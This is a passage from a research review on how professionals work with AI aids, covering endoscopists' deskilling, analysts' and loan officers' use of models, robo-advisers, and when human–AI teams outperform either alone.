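The software helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. After adjustment for differences between the endoscopists, their later detection rate was about the same as their first. The experienced group hardly changed at any stage. The less experienced group had found more polyps from the start, so the software widened the gap between the groups, which counts against calling it a substitute for skill. The less experienced endoscopists may have looked more carefully, or overestimated the size of small polyps.

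The Norwegian results do not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced group, they are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent or a rise to about 31. Ordinary learning by the third stage could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the software was removed.

Both studies' findings may be correct. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, it is probably a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, so they may have been missing mainly small growths.

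Two other studies suggest that endoscopists may learn from working with AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, among 53 endoscopists followed for three years, those who already found many adenomas kept getting better at unaided examinations after AI arrived, while the others did not change significantly. Those who improved could have done so for other reasons over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six people.

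### Today's output and tomorrow's skill

Aouad and colleagues model how an aid that helps with every task can still lower output in the long run. In their model, a worker's input to a task is effort plus a joint contribution from skill and the tool. Each extra unit of input adds less output than the last, while effort is always tiring, so the worker stops when more effort is no longer worth it.

Suppose that point comes at 10 units of input. If skill and the tool together supply 4 units, the worker adds 6 units of effort. If a better tool raises the total to 7, the worker adds only 3 and produces the same amount. Output rises only for workers whose skill and tool together supply more than 10. But people build skill through effort, so as effort falls, fewer workers become that skilled.

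A hypothetical support centre illustrates how this can affect a whole workforce. Without a tool, a novice resolves 2 issues an hour and an expert resolves 4. The tool raises these figures to 2.5 and 4.2. Each year, 10 per cent of the experts leave and novices replace them. Without the tool, 30 per cent of novices become experts each year, but with it only 10 per cent do, because they practise less.

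| | Share of experts | Issues per worker per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 75% | 3.50 |
| With the tool, at first | 75% | 3.78 |
| With the tool, in the long run | 50% | 3.35 |

Output rises by 8 per cent when the tool arrives but ends up 4 per cent below its original level, even though the tool helps every novice and every expert throughout. Output takes about five years to fall below that level, so a trial of a few months would find a gain. The tool lowers long-run output only if it cuts the share of novices who become experts each year from 30 per cent to below about 14 per cent. If the tool instead helped novices learn, as the outages suggest the real support tool did, the long-run gain would be larger than the initial one.

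The tool's long-run effect also depends on staff turnover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 per cent of contact-centre agents leave each year. If the experts in the example left at that rate, few workers would be experts with or without the tool, and the tool would raise long-run output by about 3 per cent despite the lost practice. The Polish endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so a hospital has much more to lose than a contact centre from an aid that weakens skill.

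Unreliable tools can cause a similar problem without any loss of skill. A worker who expects the tool to do most of a task puts in less effort, and so produces less when the tool fails. Aouad and colleagues show that average output can fall if a tool becomes more capable when it works but fails just as often. Whether it falls depends on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish.

### Experiments on practice with AI

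The model assumes that effort builds skill and that help reduces effort. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested this with 124 people who solved logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object. People offered cheap hints asked for about twice as many as those offered expensive ones. Between the first and last stages, speed rose by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones.

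The pattern fits the model's prediction, but the difference between no hints and cheap hints is significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test. People who worked alone for more of their time before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers controlled for this, the number of hints people requested made no difference. However, the researchers did not assign how long people worked alone, so those who did so for longer may have been more motivated.

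Help that gives away the answer seems to do the most harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and others in high-school maths. Access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered their grades in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of answers also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Aouad and colleagues, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test than those who learned without it, and were not significantly more productive while learning. Developers who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

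Chess computers are an older example of a tool that adds to practice, since they replace the opponent and the player still does the thinking. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players.

Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed these signs more strongly improved slightly less, unless they had also qualified for elite contests that prohibit AI. Among recent entrants to one such contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards these signs were on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the contest entrants use AI to support their practice, while many others use it to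 avoid practising. But programmers who improve without AI will also solve more problems at the first attempt, which could explain the contest result.

An experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and others, which Yao also describes, comes closest to professional work. For three months some of the lawyers drafted with AI, which improved their drafts. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or poorly. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a similar split can arise when people differ in how well they judge the AI's output, because those who start with an advantage put in more effort and pull further ahead.

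## Stock analysts, loan officers and automated investment advice

Stock analysts at banks and brokerage firms each publish research on a handful of companies. They forecast a company's earnings and its share price in 12 months, and advise clients to buy, hold or sell. The actual price becomes public whatever the analyst predicted, so studies of analysts don't have the selective labels problem that the bail studies had. Researchers can also give a model the information that was public on a particular day and compare its forecast with an analyst's from the same day.

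### A model that forecasts share prices

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built such a model for the years 2001 to 2018. It used each company's accounts and past share prices, the state of its industry, economic indicators such as interest rates and the oil price, and the tone of the company's official filings. They left out analysts' forecasts so that the model could not copy them. They usually trained it on data from the previous three years and combined the predictions of three machine-learning methods. Analysts beat a simple linear formula in 76 per cent of forecasts, but the combined predictions in only 44 per cent.

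The final version of the study, published in 2024, covers about 1.15 million price forecasts by 11,890 analysts, according to Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* The model came closer than the analyst to the actual price in 54.5 per cent of cases. This lead is small and varies from year to year. In the 2022 draft, analysts were closer in only 26 per cent of comparisons in 2001 but 52 per cent in 2010. When the whole market falls, most optimistic forecasts fail together, so the sample provides far fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

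Much of the model's lead seems to come from analysts' optimism. In the draft, the median analyst's forecast was 8 per cent too high. Analysts have reasons to please the companies they cover, because those companies may be clients of their employer and the companies' managers give them information. When Cao and colleagues predicted each analyst's bias and subtracted it, the analysts' share of wins rose from 44.2 to 48.2 per cent, which closed about 69 per cent of the gap to 50 per cent.

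Analysts did relatively well with small companies, companies in financial distress, and those whose value lies in intangible assets such as brands and research. The model did relatively well when a company had published a lot of information. The 7 per cent of analysts who had done better than most of their colleagues in each of the previous five years beat the model in 49.3 per cent of comparisons.

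The result was reversed for earnings, where analysts beat the model 69 per cent of the time. However, earnings are a less neutral test because managers sometimes adjust them to meet analysts' forecasts. Success on historical prices also does not guarantee profits. According to Morningstar, a 2022 study by Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found that funds using machine learning to pick stocks did not significantly outperform the market after adjusting for risk.

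### Adding analysts' forecasts to the model

Cao and colleagues then gave the model the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. The researchers' own account, IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), and Morningstar's summary together give these results:

| Comparison of price forecasts | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Model against analysts | 54.5% |
| Model with analysts' forecasts against analysts | 57.8% |
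| Model with analysts' forecasts against model alone | 54.8% |

The combined forecast's largest improvement was in avoiding extreme errors, which the researchers defined as those larger than 90 per cent of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. Analysts made such errors in 9.3 per cent of forecasts and the model in 7.8 per cent. According to LSU's *Man, Machine, and the Future of Work* (2025), the combined forecast avoided about 90 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors and 43 per cent of the model's.

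The 43 per cent figure better measures what the analysts contributed, because the model alone would also have avoided most of their extreme errors. In the 2022 draft, analysts made extreme errors in 10.8 per cent of forecasts, and both the analyst and the model did so in 2.5 per cent of forecasts. The model alone therefore avoided about 77 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors, and the combined forecast avoided 76 per cent.

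These results show that analysts knew useful things that were missing from the model. We can't tell from them whether analysts would forecast better with the model, because no analyst saw its output. Software combined their forecasts with the model's, a step that the radiologists in the X-ray experiment handled badly.

Cao and colleagues came closer to studying people using tools when they examined the effect of satellite images of shops' car parks, which investors use to estimate sales. After such images became available for a company, its analysts improved relative to the model, but only if their employers were hiring many AI specialists. But the model didn't have the images, so the analysts may have gained from the extra data rather than from working with AI.

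### How analysts responded to competition

Grennan and Michaely (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, studied what analysts did between 2010 and 2016 as investors began to use AI for similar research. They could not observe how much investors used AI for each stock, so they used the number of social media posts about the stock as a proxy, reasoning that AI can do more where data are plentiful. The counts came from TipRanks, a company that publishes AI-generated stock ratings. Michaely owns a stake in TipRanks and sits on its board.

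Companies that attract many posts differ from others in many ways, so the researchers looked for a cause of posts that was unrelated to the company. They used the length of headlines in *USA Today*. The space that advertisements leave on the page limits the length of a headline, and short headlines attract more posts. Across millions of headlines, length was almost unrelated to the company's characteristics. The researchers could therefore estimate how analysts responded to the extra posts that short headlines produced.

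Analysts were 10 per cent more likely than usual to stop covering a stock if it was among those with the most data, and 7 per cent less likely to start covering such a stock. Those who covered many of these stocks also left the profession at a higher rate, which rose from 3.9 to about 4.5 per cent a quarter. For highly accurate analysts, the rate rose from 0.7 to about 1.1 per cent. AI therefore seems to have substituted for some expert labour.

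Analysts who stayed spent more effort on work that software could not do. They attended about 25 per cent more meetings with companies' managers and large investors. They also asked more questions on conference calls, fewer of them about sales and profits and more about things that are hard to measure, such as brands.

The effect on quality is less clear. Grennan and Michaely reported in 2021 that forecasts became significantly more accurate, but in slides from 2022 they describe the link as weak and warn that the loss of talented analysts may offset some of the improvement.

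The evidence on departures also has a weakness. Analysts seem unlikely to change careers because of a few months of extra posts after some short headlines, and posts can reach investors without any AI. The researchers did find fewer analysts per stock when they used a measure closer to what AI investors do, the number of automated programs downloading a company's filings.

### Language models and analysts' reports

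Language models have since made it possible to analyse a company without building a specialised model. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 standardised financial statements with the companies' names removed and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. GPT-4 predicted the direction more accurately than analysts, and did relatively well where analysts tended to struggle. In another study, which the asset manager Mirova summarises, however, GPT outperformed analysts in only somewhat more than 25% of the company quarters and was poor at recognising when it lacked the information it needed.

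Neither comparison involved analysts using a language model. *Generative AI for Analysts*, by Xue, Zhang and Zhu, examines analysts' work after the financial data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it wrote timelier reports that drew on 40 per cent more sources and covered 34 per cent more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 per cent.

Xue and colleagues attribute the errors to the analysts struggling to weigh a more balanced mix of good and bad news, especially when they already had a lot to think about. If so, the tool helped them gather information but made prediction harder. Clients may still value a fuller report, since investors in a survey that Grennan and Michaely cite ranked earnings forecasts among the least important things they want from analysts. But a better report is not evidence of a better decision, and the same was true of the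 Kenyan clinical officers' notes.

### Lenders who could adjust a credit limit

Researchers can test overrides more directly in credit decisions, because they can vary how easily a lender may depart from the software. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 businesses that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to estimate whether each customer would pay on time and then recommended a credit limit.

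From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders could use a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit in the platform's credit report. Many lenders needed this report to get a loan approved, so departing from its recommendation had been awkward.

Lenders with the slider deviated from the recommendations by 18 per cent more than the control group. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, shifting credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers.

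The reduction in credit risk came from private companies that had no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. A supplier that deals with a customer every week may know about the customer's orders and problems before they appear in a database. The lenders seem to have used this contextual information well, but it was valuable only where the model had little data.

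When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk and their sales orders rose more. The model predicted late payment but did not include future sales. A lender who accepts a riskier customer to win more business may therefore agree with the model's prediction and differ only in judgement, in the economists' sense. In the published version, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) report that, across their portfolios, lenders with the slider reduced credit risk more and increased sales orders more.

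The experiment compares more discretion with less, not people with a machine. Before the slider was introduced, actual credit differed from the recommendation by an average of 62 per cent, so the control group was far from automated. The treatment group also received an email and an invitation to an online class urging them to use what they knew, which may have made them pay closer attention. Costello serves on Credit2B's advisory board.

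### Loan officers with the final say

Loan officers' discretion had less impressive results at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loans that the company approved in 2024. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company had let AI decide every application. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough, and the AI rejected too many applicants for the business to grow. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The officers read the AI's report, which draws on more than 20,000 variables and sometimes uses language models, and then talk to the applicant for about half an hour.

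The AI would have refused 61 per cent of the loans that officers approved. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit from following the AI. On average, the officers' decisions earned less, by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, although they earned more in 52 per cent of cases.

These figures leave out the applications that officers rejected, so they don't count the bad loans that officers refused but the AI would have made. The comparison also measures profit per loan, but the company had hired the officers mainly to approve more loans.

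The officers did better when their written comments contained information that was hard to quantify, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the borrower was facing a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or did not know the borrower's industry, and slightly worse in the half-hour before dinner.

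In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers by their default rates as well as by the number of loans they approved. Private information then became more useful and most of the conflicts of interest did less harm. But fatigue and complicated applications did more harm, perhaps because the officers now had more to consider.

People also struggled with complexity in *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams. Loans that an algorithm approved and priced earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate than those that people handled. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones.

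This seems to contradict the finding that stock analysts do best with unusual companies. But a case can be difficult because important facts are missing from the data or because there are too many facts to weigh. An expert may be able to find the missing facts, whereas software is better at weighing many facts at once.

Lenders can also try to change how officers treat the software's advice. In a field experiment by Tian Lu and others, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

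### Robo-advice for investors

Investors can also get advice directly from robo-advisers, programs that recommend or manage a portfolio of investments. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied one that built portfolios to suit each investor's existing holdings and preferences. Investors who had held few stocks bought more of them, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those who were already well diversified ended up with fewer stocks.

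An earlier version, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (2018), reports that the tool increased diversification for investors with fewer than five stocks and barely affected it for those with more than ten.

Arithmetic explains most of this difference. If stocks have equal and independent company-specific risks, spreading money evenly over n stocks reduces this risk to 1/√n of its level for a single stock. An investor with three stocks bears 58 per cent of the single-stock level. Adding nine stocks reduces this to 29 per cent, but adding another nine reduces it only to 22 per cent. The tool therefore narrowed the gap between investors, as a substitute for skill would.

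Investors who chose to use the tool traded more and had more money invested than those who did not. The two groups had similar contact with human advisers beforehand, so the tool did not mainly attract either people without an adviser or advisers' existing clients. This comparison does not show whether users consulted their advisers less afterwards.

*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) gives a clearer case of software reaching people who had invested without advice. It studied investors who had run their own portfolios before joining a large American "hybrid" service, which pairs software with human advisers. These investors moved from individual stocks and actively managed funds into cheap index funds, stopped favouring their home market, and got better returns for the risk they took. The service replaced these investors' own decisions rather than an adviser's, and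 may even have created work for advisers.

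## When an expert with an aid beats both the expert and the aid alone

Stock analysts' forecasts improved a model that already outperformed the analysts, but software combined their forecasts with the model's. Professionals who combine an aid's output with their own knowledge rarely do better than both the aid alone and their own unaided judgment. Most of the radiologists, bail judges and physicians did no better than the aid alone. The Colorado social workers probably did better than theirs, although the trial could not prove it.

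An expert with an aid outperforms both the expert and the aid alone only if the expert knows something relevant that the aid lacks, recognises the cases where it matters, and weighs it correctly against the aid's output. If the expert overrides the aid wrongly as often as rightly, the combination does no better than the aid alone.

### How common team gains are

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, they would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3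 points lower than the better of the two. Part of the shortfall may be an artefact, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be one that chance has raised.

The results depended strongly on who was better alone. Where people were, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

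| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But nobody experimentally varied how hard the tasks were for people, so the tasks may also differ in other ways. For example, an AI's mistakes may be easier to see in a photograph of a bird than in a hotel review.

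Decisions between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27. Creative tasks, such as writing, showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In a creative task, people can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

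Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 later papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Teams gained more when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

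Medical studies of AI aids often don't report how the AI performs alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. The review *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found that software alone caught 89 per cent of fractures on CT scans, readers using it caught 88 per cent, and unaided readers caught 83 per cent. False alarms were about equally common in all three groups. Only three studies in that review tested readers using the software.

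### Overlapping information

An expert can add little to an aid that uses the same evidence. Amin and colleagues model the expert and the aid as each holding some of the clues about a case, and define their overlap, λ, as the share of the aid's clues that the expert already has. If the aid uses 50 clues and the expert has 40 of them, λ is 0.8.

In their main model, the expert knows how reliable each source is but treats the aid's output as entirely new evidence, one of the errors the radiologists made. The average squared error of an expert with the aid is then

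error = 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

P is the strength of what everyone knows about such cases in general, H is the strength of the expert's clues, and A is the strength of the aid's clues. The term 1/T is what the error would be if no clues overlapped. The other term is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because repeated clues add no information and partly because the expert counts them twice. The expert alone has an error of 1/(P + H), and the aid alone has an error of 1/(P + A).

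Suppose general knowledge is worth 100 clues and the expert has another 100 about the case. With the error scaled so that general knowledge alone gives 100, the formulas give:

| Aid's clues | Share the expert already has | Expert alone | Aid alone | Expert with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 50 | 67 | 43 |
| 400 | 20% | 50 | 20 | 21 |
| 50 | 80% | 50 | 67 | 53 |
| 120 | 80% | 50 | 45 | 50 |

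When the overlap is 20 per cent, even a weak aid helps the expert, and the aid should decide alone only once it has about three times as many clues as the expert. When the overlap is 80 per cent, a weak aid makes the expert's decisions worse. The aid overtakes the unaided expert at 100 clues but starts to help the expert only above 120, so the best arrangement changes from the expert alone to the aid alone, with no stage at which they should work together.

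This happens when λ exceeds 1/2 + H/(2(P + H)), which is 75 per cent in the example. When λ is between 50 and 75 per cent, a weak aid does harm, a stronger one produces a team gain, and a still stronger one should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues argue that better AI does not by itself reduce the overlap between the aid's evidence and the expert's, because an aid that extracts more clues from the same records will find clues familiar and unfamiliar to experts in roughly the same proportions as before. New kinds of data could change the overlap. They suggest training aids to predict what experts miss, and training experts to allow for the evidence they share with the aid.

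In the model, a strong enough aid always does better alone than with the expert, but only because the expert never learns to allow for the overlap between the aid's information and their own. The model also leaves out the error of giving the aid too little weight, which offset much of the double counting among radiologists.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining two parties' probabilities into a decision, such as following whoever is more confident, is safe in every situation. The proof applies to yes-or-no questions where all mistakes count equally and both parties are calibrated, which means that when either gives a probability of 80 per cent, the answer is yes 80 per cent of the time.

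The theorem shows that if a rule for combining the judgments of an expert and an aid never does worse than the less accurate of the two, whatever the situation, it must always follow the same one, except where the other is completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and following the more confident of the two therefore carry no such guarantee. An expert with an aid can still beat both the expert and the aid alone in a particular hospital or court.

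A made-up set of 100 patients shows how two calibrated opinions can mislead:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Aid's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Ill |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | Healthy |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | Healthy |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | Ill |

The doctor gives 75 patients an 80 per cent chance of illness, and 60 of them are ill. The doctor gives another 25 patients a 40 per cent chance, and 10 of them are ill. The doctor is therefore calibrated, as is the aid, and each is right about 75 patients. They disagree about 30 patients, all of whom are healthy. Following the more confident forecast predicts illness for all 30, and so does averaging the two forecasts, which gives 60 per cent. Either rule is right about only 60 of the 100 patients.

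A hospital with records of both opinions and the outcomes could find that disagreement here means the patient is healthy. Acting on that alone would raise the score to 90. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires such joint records, or assurance that the two parties' errors are independent. Without either, one party can still make the decisions while the other corrects only the mistakes it is certain about. Being 95 per cent sure is not enough, because the cases where the two disagree may be exactly the ones the correcting party gets wrong.

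Many experiments give people no chance to learn these patterns. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments neglected learning, for example by not telling participants which answers had been right. Human–AI teams did somewhat better in experiments that gave this feedback, but the evidence is tentative.

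### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

An organisation can also avoid asking people to weigh the AI's opinion in cases where they do it badly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky develop a way to find those cases. They measure V(x), the share of cases people decide correctly when shown that the AI puts the probability of "yes" at x. A calibrated AI deciding alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone wherever this probability exceeds V(x).

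Suppose the AI is 95 per cent confident about 100 cases and 55 per cent confident about another 100. People who see its assessment get 90 per cent of the first group right and 70 per cent of the second. The AI should decide the first group alone and leave the second to people:

| Who decides | First 100 cases | Second 100 cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 | 55 | 75% |
| People with the AI | 90 | 70 | 80% |
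| AI for the first group, people for the second | 95 | 70 | 82.5% |

The researchers don't need to know why people fall short at 95 per cent, because V(x) already reflects the effects of overconfidence, distrust and laziness. Economists therefore call it a sufficient statistic. The researchers can also use it to predict the results of untried arrangements, such as hiding the AI's assessment, provided that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption can fail if hiding the assessment groups cases that people find easy with cases they find hard. It is least plausible where people and the AI use much the same evidence, as when both read the same X-ray.

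Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking in July 2024. They asked 1,501 American adults to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's assessment of each statement and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not do. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, had a chance to earn $20 more for accurate probabilities, and learned the right answer after each statement.

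These participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time. But the gap between them varied widely with GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the estimate was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to copy GPT-4o.

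In September 2024, the researchers tried five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without GPT-4o's assessments | 68.9% |
| People with its assessments | 72.3% |
| People with a simplified assessment at one of three levels | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its assessments | 74.7% |
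| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its assessments | 74.9% |

Both forms of selective automation outperformed people alone and GPT-4o alone. Almost all of the gain came from assigning each statement to either a person or GPT-4o. Showing people the assessments for the statements they handled added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). When the assessment was between 33 and 69 per cent, people's accuracy barely changed with it, so seeing it could help them little. A statistical formula that combined people's answers with GPT-4o's assessments reached 75.3 per cent, so combining the two better would have added little.

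Selective automation also saved time. Participants who saw assessments for every statement spent an average of 45 seconds on each. With selective automation, the average over all statements fell to 20 seconds when participants saw the assessments and 16 seconds when they did not.

People put in less effort when GPT-4o gave a confident rating. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50 per cent chance of being true. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort did little harm to the quality of people's own information, except for statements GPT-4o confidently rated as false.

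Participants were overconfident. In the first stage, 16 per cent of the statements they called definitely true were false, and 29 per cent of those they called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, and correcting their underuse of GPT-4o's assessments by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, had mainly given the algorithm too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but distrust outside advice more.

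The method's predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without assessments, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also easier for people.

The researchers used the 2024 measurements to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model judged 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. People should still decide 13.9 per cent of them, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people saw the model's assessments and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83 per cent. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than measured, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 errors the researchers checked. The predictions assume that people would respond to the new model as they did to GPT-4o.

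All of these arrangements involve one-way advice, and conversation may work differently. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked interactively with AI scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than people alone, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve. In a second dataset, people who only received the AI's advice gained nothing on questions it got wrong. The main gains are measured against people alone, so they do not show that people working with AI beat the AI alone. The AI substituted for skill at solving problems alone but complemented skill at working with AI, and the two skills were only moderately related.

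### Recommendations that allow for overrides

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers should choose the recommendations that lead people to make the best decisions. Designers usually choose those that would be best if everyone followed them, but a recommendation matters only if it changes someone's decision. If experts will sensibly ignore the aid in some cases, the designer should choose the advice that works best in the others.

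In one experiment, 1,083 people made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. Someone who used either piece of information perfectly, but alone, would have made the right decision 76 per cent of the time.

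| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best recommendation if everyone obeys | 76.2% |
| Same, but silent where people should know better | 78.8% |
| Best recommendation for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Best for non-engineers, with some silence | 80.1% |

Participants using the ordinary algorithm did no better than it would have done alone. The best design outperformed the ordinary one by more than 5 points, although their advice differed on only one of the five personality types. A majority of applicants of that type were good, but not a majority of those who weren't engineers. The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring all of them. The best design recommended hiring none, leaving participants to hire the engineers against its advice, which they usually did.

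Even so, participants using the last design in the table made about five mistakes in 25 decisions, while a perfect reasoner using it would have made one. The simpler advice may have been easier to use. The benefits of the new designs were clearer among people who had correctly answered questions about how their algorithm worked.

The designers of this game knew exactly what participants could see, but a hospital or bank doesn't know exactly what its experts can see. For real decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from people's past mistakes. If all errors are equally serious, the aid should recommend approving a type of applicant when more than half of those rejected by unaided officers would have turned out well, and recommend rejecting a type when more than half of those the officers approved turned out badly. Otherwise it should usually make no recommendation. This is safe if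 people are at least as likely to follow advice where they would have been wrong as where they would have been right. Many of the bail judges' overrides suggest that this condition may not hold. The selective labels problem also hides any mistaken rejections.

### Knowledge that leaves the decision unchanged

Experts may have information that improves an aid's predictions without improving any decisions. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) shows that consulting an expert has value only if the expert's opinion could change the best action. Suppose an aid estimates a patient's risk of disease at 10 per cent, and a doctor's observation correctly raises the estimate to 30 per cent. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50 per cent, the doctor should not treat the patient either way. But if missing the disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient,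 the threshold is about 17 per cent, and the observation changes the best action to treatment.

Shah and colleagues applied this to five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. With a treatment threshold of 50 per cent, in all 25 combinations the readings tended to be more valuable for decisions in the cases where they improved the model's predictions more. With a threshold of 83 per cent, the readings had no estimated value for decisions in 18 of the 25. Even among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97 per cent of the readings would not have changed the decision.

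If radiologists can review only some cases, a hospital should therefore choose those where a review is likely to change the treatment. In a simulation with the 50 per cent threshold, reviewing the tenth of cases chosen this way raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the cases where radiologists would most improve the predictions raised it by 4.6 points, and choosing at random raised it by 3.9. These gains are large because the model was poor. Reviewing a random half of the cases raised accuracy by 20 points, and a better model would leave radiologists much less to correct. Using the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the answer key may also have exaggerated the gains.

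## Who has the final say, and who takes up an aid

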